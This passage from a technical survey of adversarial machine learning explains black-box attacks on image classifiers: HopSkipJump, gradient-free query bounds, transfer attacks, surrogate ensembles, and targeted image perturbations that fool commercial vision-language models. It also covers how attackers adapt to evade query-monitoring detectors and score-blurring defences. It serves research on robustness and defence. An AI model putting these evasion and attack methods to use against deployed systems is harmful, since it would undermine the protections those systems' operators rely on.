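The Boundary Attack throws away every failed step, although a failure also shows where the boundary lies. Chen and colleagues used the failures too. Each round of their attack, HopSkipJump, has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** Blend the current wrongly labelled picture with the original and use binary search to find the blend where the label switches. Each query halves the remaining interval. At the precision that Chen and colleagues chose for $\ell_2$ attacks, this takes about 26 queries on an ImageNet picture.
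2. **Estimate its direction.** Add $B$ small random patterns $u_b$ to the boundary picture, one at a time, and query each result. Let $\phi$ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is not. The estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

3. **Jump.** Move the picture along $\hat{g}$, away from the boundary and into the region of wrong labels. If the label turns right again, halve the step until it doesn't. Then return to the first part.

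Here $\delta$ is a small constant. The formula averages the patterns that led to a wrong label and subtracts those that didn't, so the result points across the boundary. Chen and colleagues proved that, as $\delta$ shrinks, the direction of the expected estimate approaches that of the true gradient at the boundary. The first round uses 100 patterns, and later rounds use more.

If the picture lies exactly on the boundary and the boundary is flat nearby, replacing a score with a yes or no loses little information about the gradient. With $B$ measured slopes in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{B/d}$. With only the signs of those slopes, it is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\sqrt{B/d}$, or 80% as large, and the attacker needs 57% more patterns to match the original accuracy. But natural evolution strategies use two queries to measure each slope, while finding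 its sign at the boundary takes one, so a yes-or-no answer there is worth about as much per query as a score.

Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack must therefore have another cause. One likely cause is that the attack starts far from the original picture, especially when it is targeted. Chen and colleagues suspected that an attack can also get stuck when it starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class. Their results on ResNet-50, which give the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original for 100 ImageNet pictures, fit this explanation.

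| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached a distance of 0.96 with a targeted attack on ImageNet. HopSkipJump matched that in 10,000 to 15,000 queries when any wrong label counted as success, but the distance for its targeted version was still more than ten times as large after 20,000 queries. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the targeted version matched white-box attacks in 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

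### What theory predicts

According to a general result in optimisation theory, a search without the gradient takes about $d$ times as many steps as one with it, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

The factor arises because a random direction is usually poorly aligned with the gradient. Suppose a function $f$ of $d$ variables has gradient $g$, and the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. One well-chosen step against the gradient lowers $f$ by at least $\|g\|^2/2L$. A well-chosen step along a random unit vector $u$ lowers it by at least $(g \cdot u)^2/2L$. On average, $(g \cdot u)^2$ is $\|g\|^2/d$, so the random step guarantees only $1/d$ as much progress on average.

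Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, analyzed how much slower minimization is without the gradient. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one. For smooth convex functions, gradient descent that starts at a distance $R$ from the minimum has an error of order $LR^2/k$ after $k$ steps, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes. Their method compares two function values along a random direction at each step. Its error is of order $dLR^2/k$, where $d$ is the number of variables, so it needs about $d$ times as many steps to reach the same error.

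*Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) studies convex functions that the searcher can observe only through random samples. If the gradients have a typical size of at most $G$, a searcher who sees them can reach an error of order $RG/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ steps, while one who sees two function values for each sample can reach $RG\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{k}$. The second error is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, and because it falls only with the square root of the number of steps, matching the first again takes $d$ times as many steps. The paper also proves that no method can do much better on every function of this kind.

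A neural network's loss isn't a convex function of the input image, and guarantees without convexity are far weaker. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* includes a bound that assumes only a limit on how steep the loss is, and under it the number of steps needed to guarantee a nearly flat point grows with $d^3$. For an ImageNet image, $d^3$ is about 3.4 quadrillion.

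### Why practice is cheaper

Suppose a white-box attack on Inception-v3 takes ten steps. The network has 268,203 inputs, so if an attack without the gradient needed $d$ times as many steps, where $d$ is the number of inputs, it would take about 2.7 million steps, or 5.4 million queries at two per step. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 11,550 queries, less than 1/400 of that number.

One reason is that the theorems concern reaching a minimum, while an attacker can stop at the first wrong label. The budgets also allow larger changes than an attack typically needs. Untargeted HopSkipJump reduced the median $\ell_\infty$ change on ResNet-50 to 0.007 in 20,000 queries, while the usual budget in these experiments is 0.05. If the network were linear, a direction with a seventh of the effect of the one HopSkipJump found would be enough within that budget.

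The attacker also has to explore fewer directions than there are inputs. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group neighbouring pixels that share a sign in the starting pattern and flip each group as a unit. This cuts the number of unknowns from about 150,000 to roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000, depending on the block size.

Without such structure, random guessing is impractical even for small images. Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of random sign patterns an attacker must try to find one reasonably aligned with the gradient, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an even chance of finding a pattern whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, their formula gives about 15 trillion guesses. That limit is loose, but a direct estimate from the normal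 distribution still gives about 50 million.

Prior knowledge also gives the attacker a better starting point. Liu and colleagues build their first pattern from the coarse and fine detail in the picture under attack, without querying the target. On ResNet-50, this pattern led to a wrong label at an average $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise, so much of the search was done before the main part of the attack began.

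For a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class gives a similar advantage. Yuan and colleagues turned photographs into sign patterns by recording whether each pixel value was higher or lower than in the original image. They checked whether shifting the original image along the pattern by any amount made the model assign the target label. On ImageNet, patterns from photographs of the target class worked 10.1% of the time, against 0.5% for photographs of other classes. RayS, an earlier attack that searches over sign patterns without such a photograph, never succeeded in their targeted ImageNet test.

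Some attacks need fewer queries because they choose them better. RayS measures how far the picture must move along each pattern before the label changes, using a binary search each time. *ADBA* (2024) instead tests two patterns at the same distance. If only one causes an error, that one is better, so the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds gradients from a surrogate, which makes the attack a hybrid.

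These shortcuts are much less effective against hardened models. With 5,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded on 81.0% of pictures against an ordinary network but only 5.7% against an adversarially trained one.

### The cost of being noticed

Sending a classifier thousands of nearly identical pictures is unusual, so a defender can look for it. The detector Blacklight computes short fingerprints from parts of each incoming picture and raises an alarm if too many match those of earlier queries. It compares queries from all users, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it.

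Honest users also send similar pictures, so a detector can mistake them for attackers. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight on sequences that included 100 of attack queries and 100 of stills from fixed cameras. On ImageNet, it flagged all the attacks but also 96 of the camera sequences. After Lee and colleagues tuned it to avoid false alarms, it flagged none of the camera sequences but only 41 of the attacks.

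After finding a group of similar pictures, their own detector also tests whether the classifier's scores for them depend on earlier scores in the sequence. An attacker chooses each query based on previous answers, so the scores tend to drift, while scores for a camera's stills mostly vary without a trend. The defender can see these scores even if the service returns only labels. This detector flagged all 100 attacks and none of the harmless sequences. In a separate test that hid attacks among thousands of ordinary queries, it identified them after an average of 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10.

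Lee and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the detector by making their queries less alike. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the adapted HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of pictures, with an average of about 23,000 queries, and the adapted Boundary Attack succeeded on 55%, with an average of about 41,000. Neither succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first stage of the new detector, but the test covered only 20 pictures from each collection. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight never detected their attack, but Lee and colleagues didn't include it in their tests.

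Detection after 45 queries would stop HopSkipJump before it finished its first gradient estimate, which takes 100 queries. It would do much less against short attacks. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and the new detector checks the scores only after at least 15 similar queries.

### Blurring the scores

Defenders can also make each answer less useful. Some add random noise to the picture or the scores, or rescale the scores by a random factor. AAA ("adversarial attack on attackers") adjusts the scores so that they appear to improve when the attacker is moving the wrong way. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores and always leaves the top label unchanged. The paper tested these defences on CIFAR-10 against Square Attack, with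 a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | |
| Noise added to the picture | 80.5% | 1% |
| Noise added to the scores | 64.1% | 0.6% |
| Random rescaling | 47.3% | 0% |
| AAA | 43.4% | 0.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 0% |

Gradient confusion can mislead an attacker without reversing the apparent gradient. In the ImageNet tests, it often turned the gradient by about 50 degrees. An attacker who tries small random steps and keeps those that seem to help would then make the wrong decision on about 28% of steps, and these mistakes accumulate. The defense also gives honest users less accurate confidence scores, which moved about twice as far from the true ones as under AAA.

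Attackers can adapt here too, for example by averaging repeated answers. Against a vision transformer defended by AAA, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of pictures, but the better of two adapted versions succeeded on 40.5%. Against gradient confusion, the better of the adapted attacks succeeded on 30.1%, slightly less than the ordinary attack's 33.8%.

A defence that leaves the top label unchanged has a more basic limit, because the attacker can ignore the scores. HopSkipJump, which uses only the top label, would get exactly the same answers with or without gradient confusion. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about 70% of untargeted attacks succeeded after 1,000 queries with perturbations within 8/255, a tighter bound than 0.05. That is more than twice Square Attack's success rate against gradient confusion, although the networks weren't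 identical, which suggests that an attacker does better to ignore the misleading scores than to use them.

Blurring therefore can't force an attacker to use more queries than a label-only attack needs. It could still help a defender who also monitors queries, because a label-only attacker usually has to send many more similar pictures to succeed.

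## How can an attack built on one network fool another it has never queried?

Monitoring queries or blurring scores helps only if the attacker sends queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, such as a public network that does the same task, and sends the target only the finished picture. The attacker does all the searching on their own machine, where gradients are easy to compute. However, the target gives no feedback, so the attacker can't correct an example that works only on the surrogate.

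### Transfer between different kinds of model

The transfer that Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 worked even between networks that had learned from different data. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether this goes beyond neural networks. They built classifiers of handwritten digits with five techniques:

- neural networks
- logistic regression, which scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixels
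- support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes
- decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training pictures

They first trained five models with each technique, each on a different set of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the examples built on one logistic regression model also fooled the others. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker within the other three techniques.

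Examples also transferred between techniques. Of those built on logistic regression, 91% fooled a support vector machine and 87% fooled a decision tree. A majority vote of all five techniques was still wrong on 44% of them. The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates between 0.8% and 38%. These rates aren't fully comparable, because the examples built on the decision tree changed the pictures much less than the others did. Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates on a target's answers, which requires querying the target.

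### When an attack fits its surrogate too closely

A stronger white-box attack can be a weaker transfer attack. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. An attack that took ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as an attack that took one large step. But on VGG-16, which neither attack had used, the ten-step attack succeeded on 36.5% of pictures and the one-step attack on 54.6%.

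An attack can overfit to its surrogate by exploiting quirks that the target doesn't share, just as a network can overfit to its training data by learning quirks that don't hold elsewhere. Most research on transfer attacks tries to keep the attack from overfitting.

One approach is to make the gradient steadier from step to step. The momentum method keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows its sign:

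$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $\Pi$ keeps the picture within the budget, and $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values puts every step on the same scale. Directions that recur across steps add up, while those that appear at only one point mostly cancel.

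Later methods in this family look for a picture whose close neighbours also have a high loss. The target's loss differs somewhat from the surrogate's, so a broad peak in the surrogate's loss is more likely than a narrow one to exist in the target's too.

Another approach is to vary the input. Before computing each gradient, the attacker resizes, shifts, crops or rotates the picture at random, so that the attack can't rely on one exact arrangement of pixels. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, average the gradients from $K$ random crops at every step:

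$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(T_k(x)), y) = \bar{g} + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \xi_k$$

$T_k$ is the $k$th random crop, $\bar{g}$ is the part of the gradient that all crops share, and $\xi_k$ is the part specific to crop $k$. Averaging leaves $\bar{g}$ unchanged. If the crop-specific parts are uncorrelated, averaging over ten crops reduces their variance to a tenth.

The peculiar part of the gradient can be very large. Zhao and colleagues found that, on vision transformers, two crops of the same picture that shared most of their area gave gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1. These networks cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a tiny shift changes the content of every patch.

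### Features, generators and altered surrogates

Some attacks disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, the numbers its middle layers compute, rather than its final scores. According to Wang and colleagues, different networks have more in common in their middle layers than in their last layers. One influential method hides random parts of the picture, averages the gradients to find the features that consistently matter for recognising the object, and then suppresses them.

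Other attackers train a separate network, called a generator, to produce perturbations for any picture. Attackers can also alter the surrogate, for example by retraining it so that its gradients follow the patterns in the data more closely.

The table gives untargeted results from the benchmark, all with ResNet-50 as the starting surrogate. ViT is a vision transformer. "Best" means the highest average over all 13 models in the benchmark, which include the surrogate and five defended models.

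| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| Best gradient method | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| Best varied-input method | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Best feature method | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| Best generator | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% |
| Best altered surrogate | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% |

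All the attacks did worst on ViT, whose design differs most from the surrogate's. Even so, the best varied-input method fooled ViT on about nine pictures in ten, using one convolutional network as the surrogate and no queries. The success rate was 12 times that of the plain attack with the same surrogate, so how the attacker uses the surrogate matters a great deal.

Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods failed to beat older ones in the same family. The newer methods had seemed better because their inventors had compared them with weak alternatives. Many of the best attacks also compute far more gradients per step.

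### Hardened networks as surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks built on surrogates adversarially trained to resist attack often work better than those built on ordinary surrogates. They used small networks of four designs as surrogates and larger networks of eight designs as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better attacks.

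| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Against ordinary targets, the hardened surrogates' advantage was only about six points, and ordinary surrogates did better when surrogate and target had closely related designs. For instance, attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks built on the hardened version reduced it to 12.0%. A hardened surrogate therefore helps most when the attacker doesn't know the target's design or knows that the target is hardened too.

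Awad and colleagues hardened the networks only mildly, training them against changes of 2/255 but attacking with changes of 16/255. They used only one attack method to compare surrogates. They took pretrained ordinary networks from a public library but trained the hardened ones themselves, so other differences in training may have contributed to their results.

### Why targeted attacks transfer badly

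*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) points out that an untargeted attack can succeed by pushing the target's features in almost any wrong direction. A targeted attack needs the same direction to lead to the wanted label in both the surrogate and the target. The paper reports that the momentum method's success rate reached up to 87.9% on some models in untargeted attacks, but only about 20% at best in targeted ones.

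Targeted attacks have since improved. The best one in the 2026 benchmark takes 300 steps and chooses a new combination of picture transformations at each step. When built on ResNet-50, it made VGG-16 give the attacker's chosen label on 80.5% of pictures, Inception-v3 on 79.4% and ViT on 41.5%. Although designed for untargeted attacks, it beat every method designed specifically for targeted ones.

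Attacking several surrogates at once also helps, because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. According to Wang and colleagues, Yanpei Liu and co-authors introduced this ensemble attack in 2016 by averaging the surrogates' predicted probabilities. In untargeted attacks with momentum, using four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%. In targeted attacks, a plain ensemble never made ViT output the attacker's chosen label, though it succeeded on nearly every picture for three of the convolutional networks. The convolutional networks may be too similar to each other for an attacker to learn from them what would fool a transformer.

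### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates of many designs. They ran targeted attacks on 100 pictures with a budget of 8/255, using five wanted labels and seven target classifiers. The success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target, the wanted label and other details of the attack. Every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. The line can't continue forever, because success can't exceed 100%. With few surrogates, the result also depends heavily on which ones the attacker happens to pick.

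Liu and colleagues found that when they averaged the gradients of more and more surrogate networks, the average shrank towards zero and the attack stalled. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks point in largely unrelated directions and cancel out. Their own attack favours changes on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

Large ensembles take time and memory, but the attacker doesn't have to use every surrogate at every step. In a test in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), attacking all four surrogates at each step took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 gigabytes of memory. Attacking a changing pair took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 gigabytes, and the average success rate fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%.

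A few queries to the target can make an ensemble of surrogates much more effective. The hybrid attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* uses the target's feedback to adjust how much weight each of 20 surrogates gets, so it searches over 20 numbers instead of about 150,000. Its targeted attacks needed about three queries on average.

### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

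Vision-language models accept pictures and reply in text. Companies keep the weights of the best-known ones secret, but these models share a component with many public ones, an encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers for the language model to use. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) explains that developers often train encoders on large picture collections first, and that the full model then inherits the encoder's weaknesses.

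Attackers use public encoders as surrogates for a commercial model, especially versions of CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions. In a targeted attack, they alter one picture until the surrogates compute similar numbers for it and a chosen target picture. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes the target picture when it is given the altered one.

Liu and colleagues did this with 12 CLIP encoders. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the object the attacker wanted in 99% of cases when that object was a cat, but 52% when it was a car. Halving the budget reduced these rates to 58% and 22%. With the larger budget, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were somewhat harder to fool, with rates of 91% and 92% for cats.

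Later models are harder to fool with the same attack. In *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack, which matches random crops of the two pictures, succeeded on 65% of pictures for GPT-4o but 34% for GPT-5-mini when it used a single CLIP surrogate. For Gemini, the rate fell from 53% on 2.5 Flash to 42% on 3 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports the same pattern for an untargeted attack on models asked whether a picture and a text matched. The attack, built on one public model, succeeded on 69% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 33% for GPT-5 Nano.

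Better attacks have made up much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues improved M-Attack by averaging over crops and using several similar target pictures instead of one. They tested it on 100 pairs of pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and an AI model judged whether the answers matched the target picture.

| Target | M-Attack | Improved, four surrogates | Improved, six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
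| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |

A match in these tests can be loose. With four surrogates, the answers contained every keyword for the attacker's chosen picture in only 20% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. All the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tried were weak against the two GPT models when the perturbation budget was 4/255.

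Untargeted attacks are much easier here too. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its attack made Claude 3.5 misdescribe 67% of pictures but produced the attacker's chosen description for only 26%. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same attack on their three newer targets, its targeted success rate was at most 3%.

An attacker can also use a public vision-language model's answers to choose which parts of an image to change. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover parts of an image and record how the model's description changes. They also check which covered parts make it easier to prompt the model into reporting the content the attacker wants. The attack uses the resulting map of important regions to concentrate its changes there, with eight public encoders as surrogates. In one version, the map comes from the public model Qwen3-VL, so the attack needs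 no queries to the target. In the other, it comes from 121 queries to the target itself.

| Target | M-Attack | Map from Qwen3-VL | Map from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 64% | 70% |

On GPT-5 and Gemini, the map made little difference. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version with queries fell from 70% to 19% without the map. A map from a different model worked almost as well, so most of the benefit came from knowing which regions matter to vision-language models in general. The gap of four to six points between the two maps could be chance, since the test used only 100 pairs of pictures.

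M-Attack's success rate was 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one group's tests and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The gap shows how much a transfer attack's success rate can vary from one test to another. It doesn't show that the newer model is easier to fool, because the two groups used different surrogates and different wanted pictures.

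## Why do separately trained networks share weaknesses?

Transfer attacks often work, so separately trained networks must react to some of the same small changes in an input. Gorton and Lewis (2025) report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. One well-known explanation starts from the data that the networks share.

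### Fragile patterns in shared data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that networks learn real patterns that people don't notice. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so the classifier learns to use any pattern that predicts them. In a picture of a cat, the ears are one such pattern, and a faint texture in the fur might be another. An attacker could reverse that texture by changing each pixel by a few intensity levels.

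They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that it averages zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

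A fragile feature ("non-robust" in the paper) meets only the first condition. On this account, an attack works by reversing fragile features, and it transfers because other networks trained on similar data rely on them too.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the visible content of a picture was a useless or misleading guide to its label. They used an ordinary network to compute a small targeted perturbation for each picture. For instance, they might alter a picture of a cat so that the network labeled it "bird", then add the altered picture to the new set with that label. To a person, nearly all the labels look wrong. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

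| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random wanted label for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same wanted label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible patterns in the training images were consistently paired with the wrong label. If every cat in the training set is labeled "bird", a network that learns what cats look like will call normal cats birds and score close to zero. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mostly from something else in the images.

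Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each picture, they took an unrelated one and adjusted it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same numbers for both. The adjusted pictures kept mainly the features that network used. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy even under attack. When they used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one to make the pictures, the resulting classifier had almost no resistance to attack.

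A further comparison links fragile features to transfer. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to make the fixed-label pictures, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs make a small sample, but the fragile-features account predicts this pattern.

### What the critics found

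Some of the visible patterns may have leaked into the random-label experiment. Pushing a picture towards "bird" can slightly strengthen its robust bird-like features, and a new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only the robust features of the random-label pictures. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, well above guessing, and a more complex classifier might have found more leakage. With the fixed-label pictures it reached only 6.8%, below guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the fixed-label result, which is the more important one.

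Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different doubt by training a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong. The network still did usefully well on the normal test. He treats the experiment with adversarial pictures as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If so, good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the network learned from fragile patterns.

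Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many adversarial examples have nothing to do with shared patterns. His attack tries to fool one network $f$ while ten others, trained separately on the same data, keep giving the right answer. At each step it moves the picture in the direction

$$-\left(\nabla_x L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\right)$$

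where $t$ is the wanted label, $y$ the correct one and $f_i$ the other networks. He then tested the examples on a newly trained network, and also repeated the fixed-label training experiment with them. All the networks were ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
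| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

A new network trained on the examples that didn't transfer also learned nothing useful from them. In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues said this strengthens the link between transfer and fragile features, and that they had never claimed such features cause every adversarial example.

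Nakkiran's result also says something about the value of the weights. Nearly every picture had a weakness peculiar to one network, close at hand for anyone with that network's gradient. A surrogate trained on the same data would not have revealed it. (His $\ell_2$ budget was 2.5, five times the standard one, which left a lot of room for such weaknesses.)

Overfitting is one source of private weaknesses. Nakkiran generated pictures that were almost entirely black or white, with a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised anything.

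Fragile features may also be less general than they first appeared. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with training methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Features that had been useful for ordinary classification were much less useful under these methods. They conclude in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that fragile features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. Such shortcuts can still explain most of the transfer between classifiers, because surrogates and targets usually learn from labels in the same way. But the finding suggests that networks trained by different methods should share fewer weaknesses.

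### Too many features in too little space

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause in how a network represents features. A layer that computes $n$ numbers has at most $n$ perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on normal pictures because few features are active at once.

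An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose a feature overlaps slightly with $m$ others, by amounts $c_1, \ldots, c_m$. Raising each of the others by a small $\delta_i$ changes the apparent strength of the first by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i c_i$$

Each term is tiny, but they can all push the same way, as the pixels do in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence for real image networks is indirect, because nobody can directly measure or control superposition in them. A tool for separating overlapping features worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, as expected if those versions have less overlap.

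Superposition accounts for transfer only if the same features overlap in separately trained networks. The toy networks give some reason to expect this, because adversarial training reduced their superposition but left its geometry much the same, which suggests that the data largely determines which features overlap. If so, this explanation is compatible with the one based on fragile features in shared data. Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain why a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial pictures.

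### How closely two gradients must agree

None of these accounts establishes how similar two networks have to be for attacks to transfer between them. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of an attack's effect on the surrogate carries over to the target.

Let $\hat{g}$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at some picture and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same picture. Within an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the best single step against the surrogate is $\delta = \epsilon\,\hat{g}/\|\hat{g}\|$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

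$$\delta \cdot g = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the target's loss must rise before the label changes. The attack then transfers if

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta > m$$

For a white-box attacker, the two gradients are the same and the cosine is 1.

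As an illustration, take a margin of 0.30 and two targets, one soft and one hardened. The numbers are made up.

| Target | $\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert$ | White-box attack | Cosine that a transfer attack needs | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1.0 | Succeeds, since 1.0 > 0.30 | Above 0.30 | 73° |
| Hardened | 0.35 | Succeeds, since 0.35 > 0.30 | Above 0.86 | 31° |

A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 would fool the soft target but fail on the hardened one, raising its loss by only 0.175. Hardening too weak to stop a white-box attacker can therefore still stop most transfer attackers. Hardening also makes the choice of surrogate matter more, which fits Awad and colleagues' finding that hardened surrogates have their largest advantage against hardened targets.

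Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker copies the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the attack's effect depends on how many of those signs match the target's. If 60% match and the entries are about equally large, the attack keeps 60% − 40% = 20% of its white-box effect. That may be enough, since the one-step test described earlier fooled the classifier on most pictures with about 60% of the signs right.

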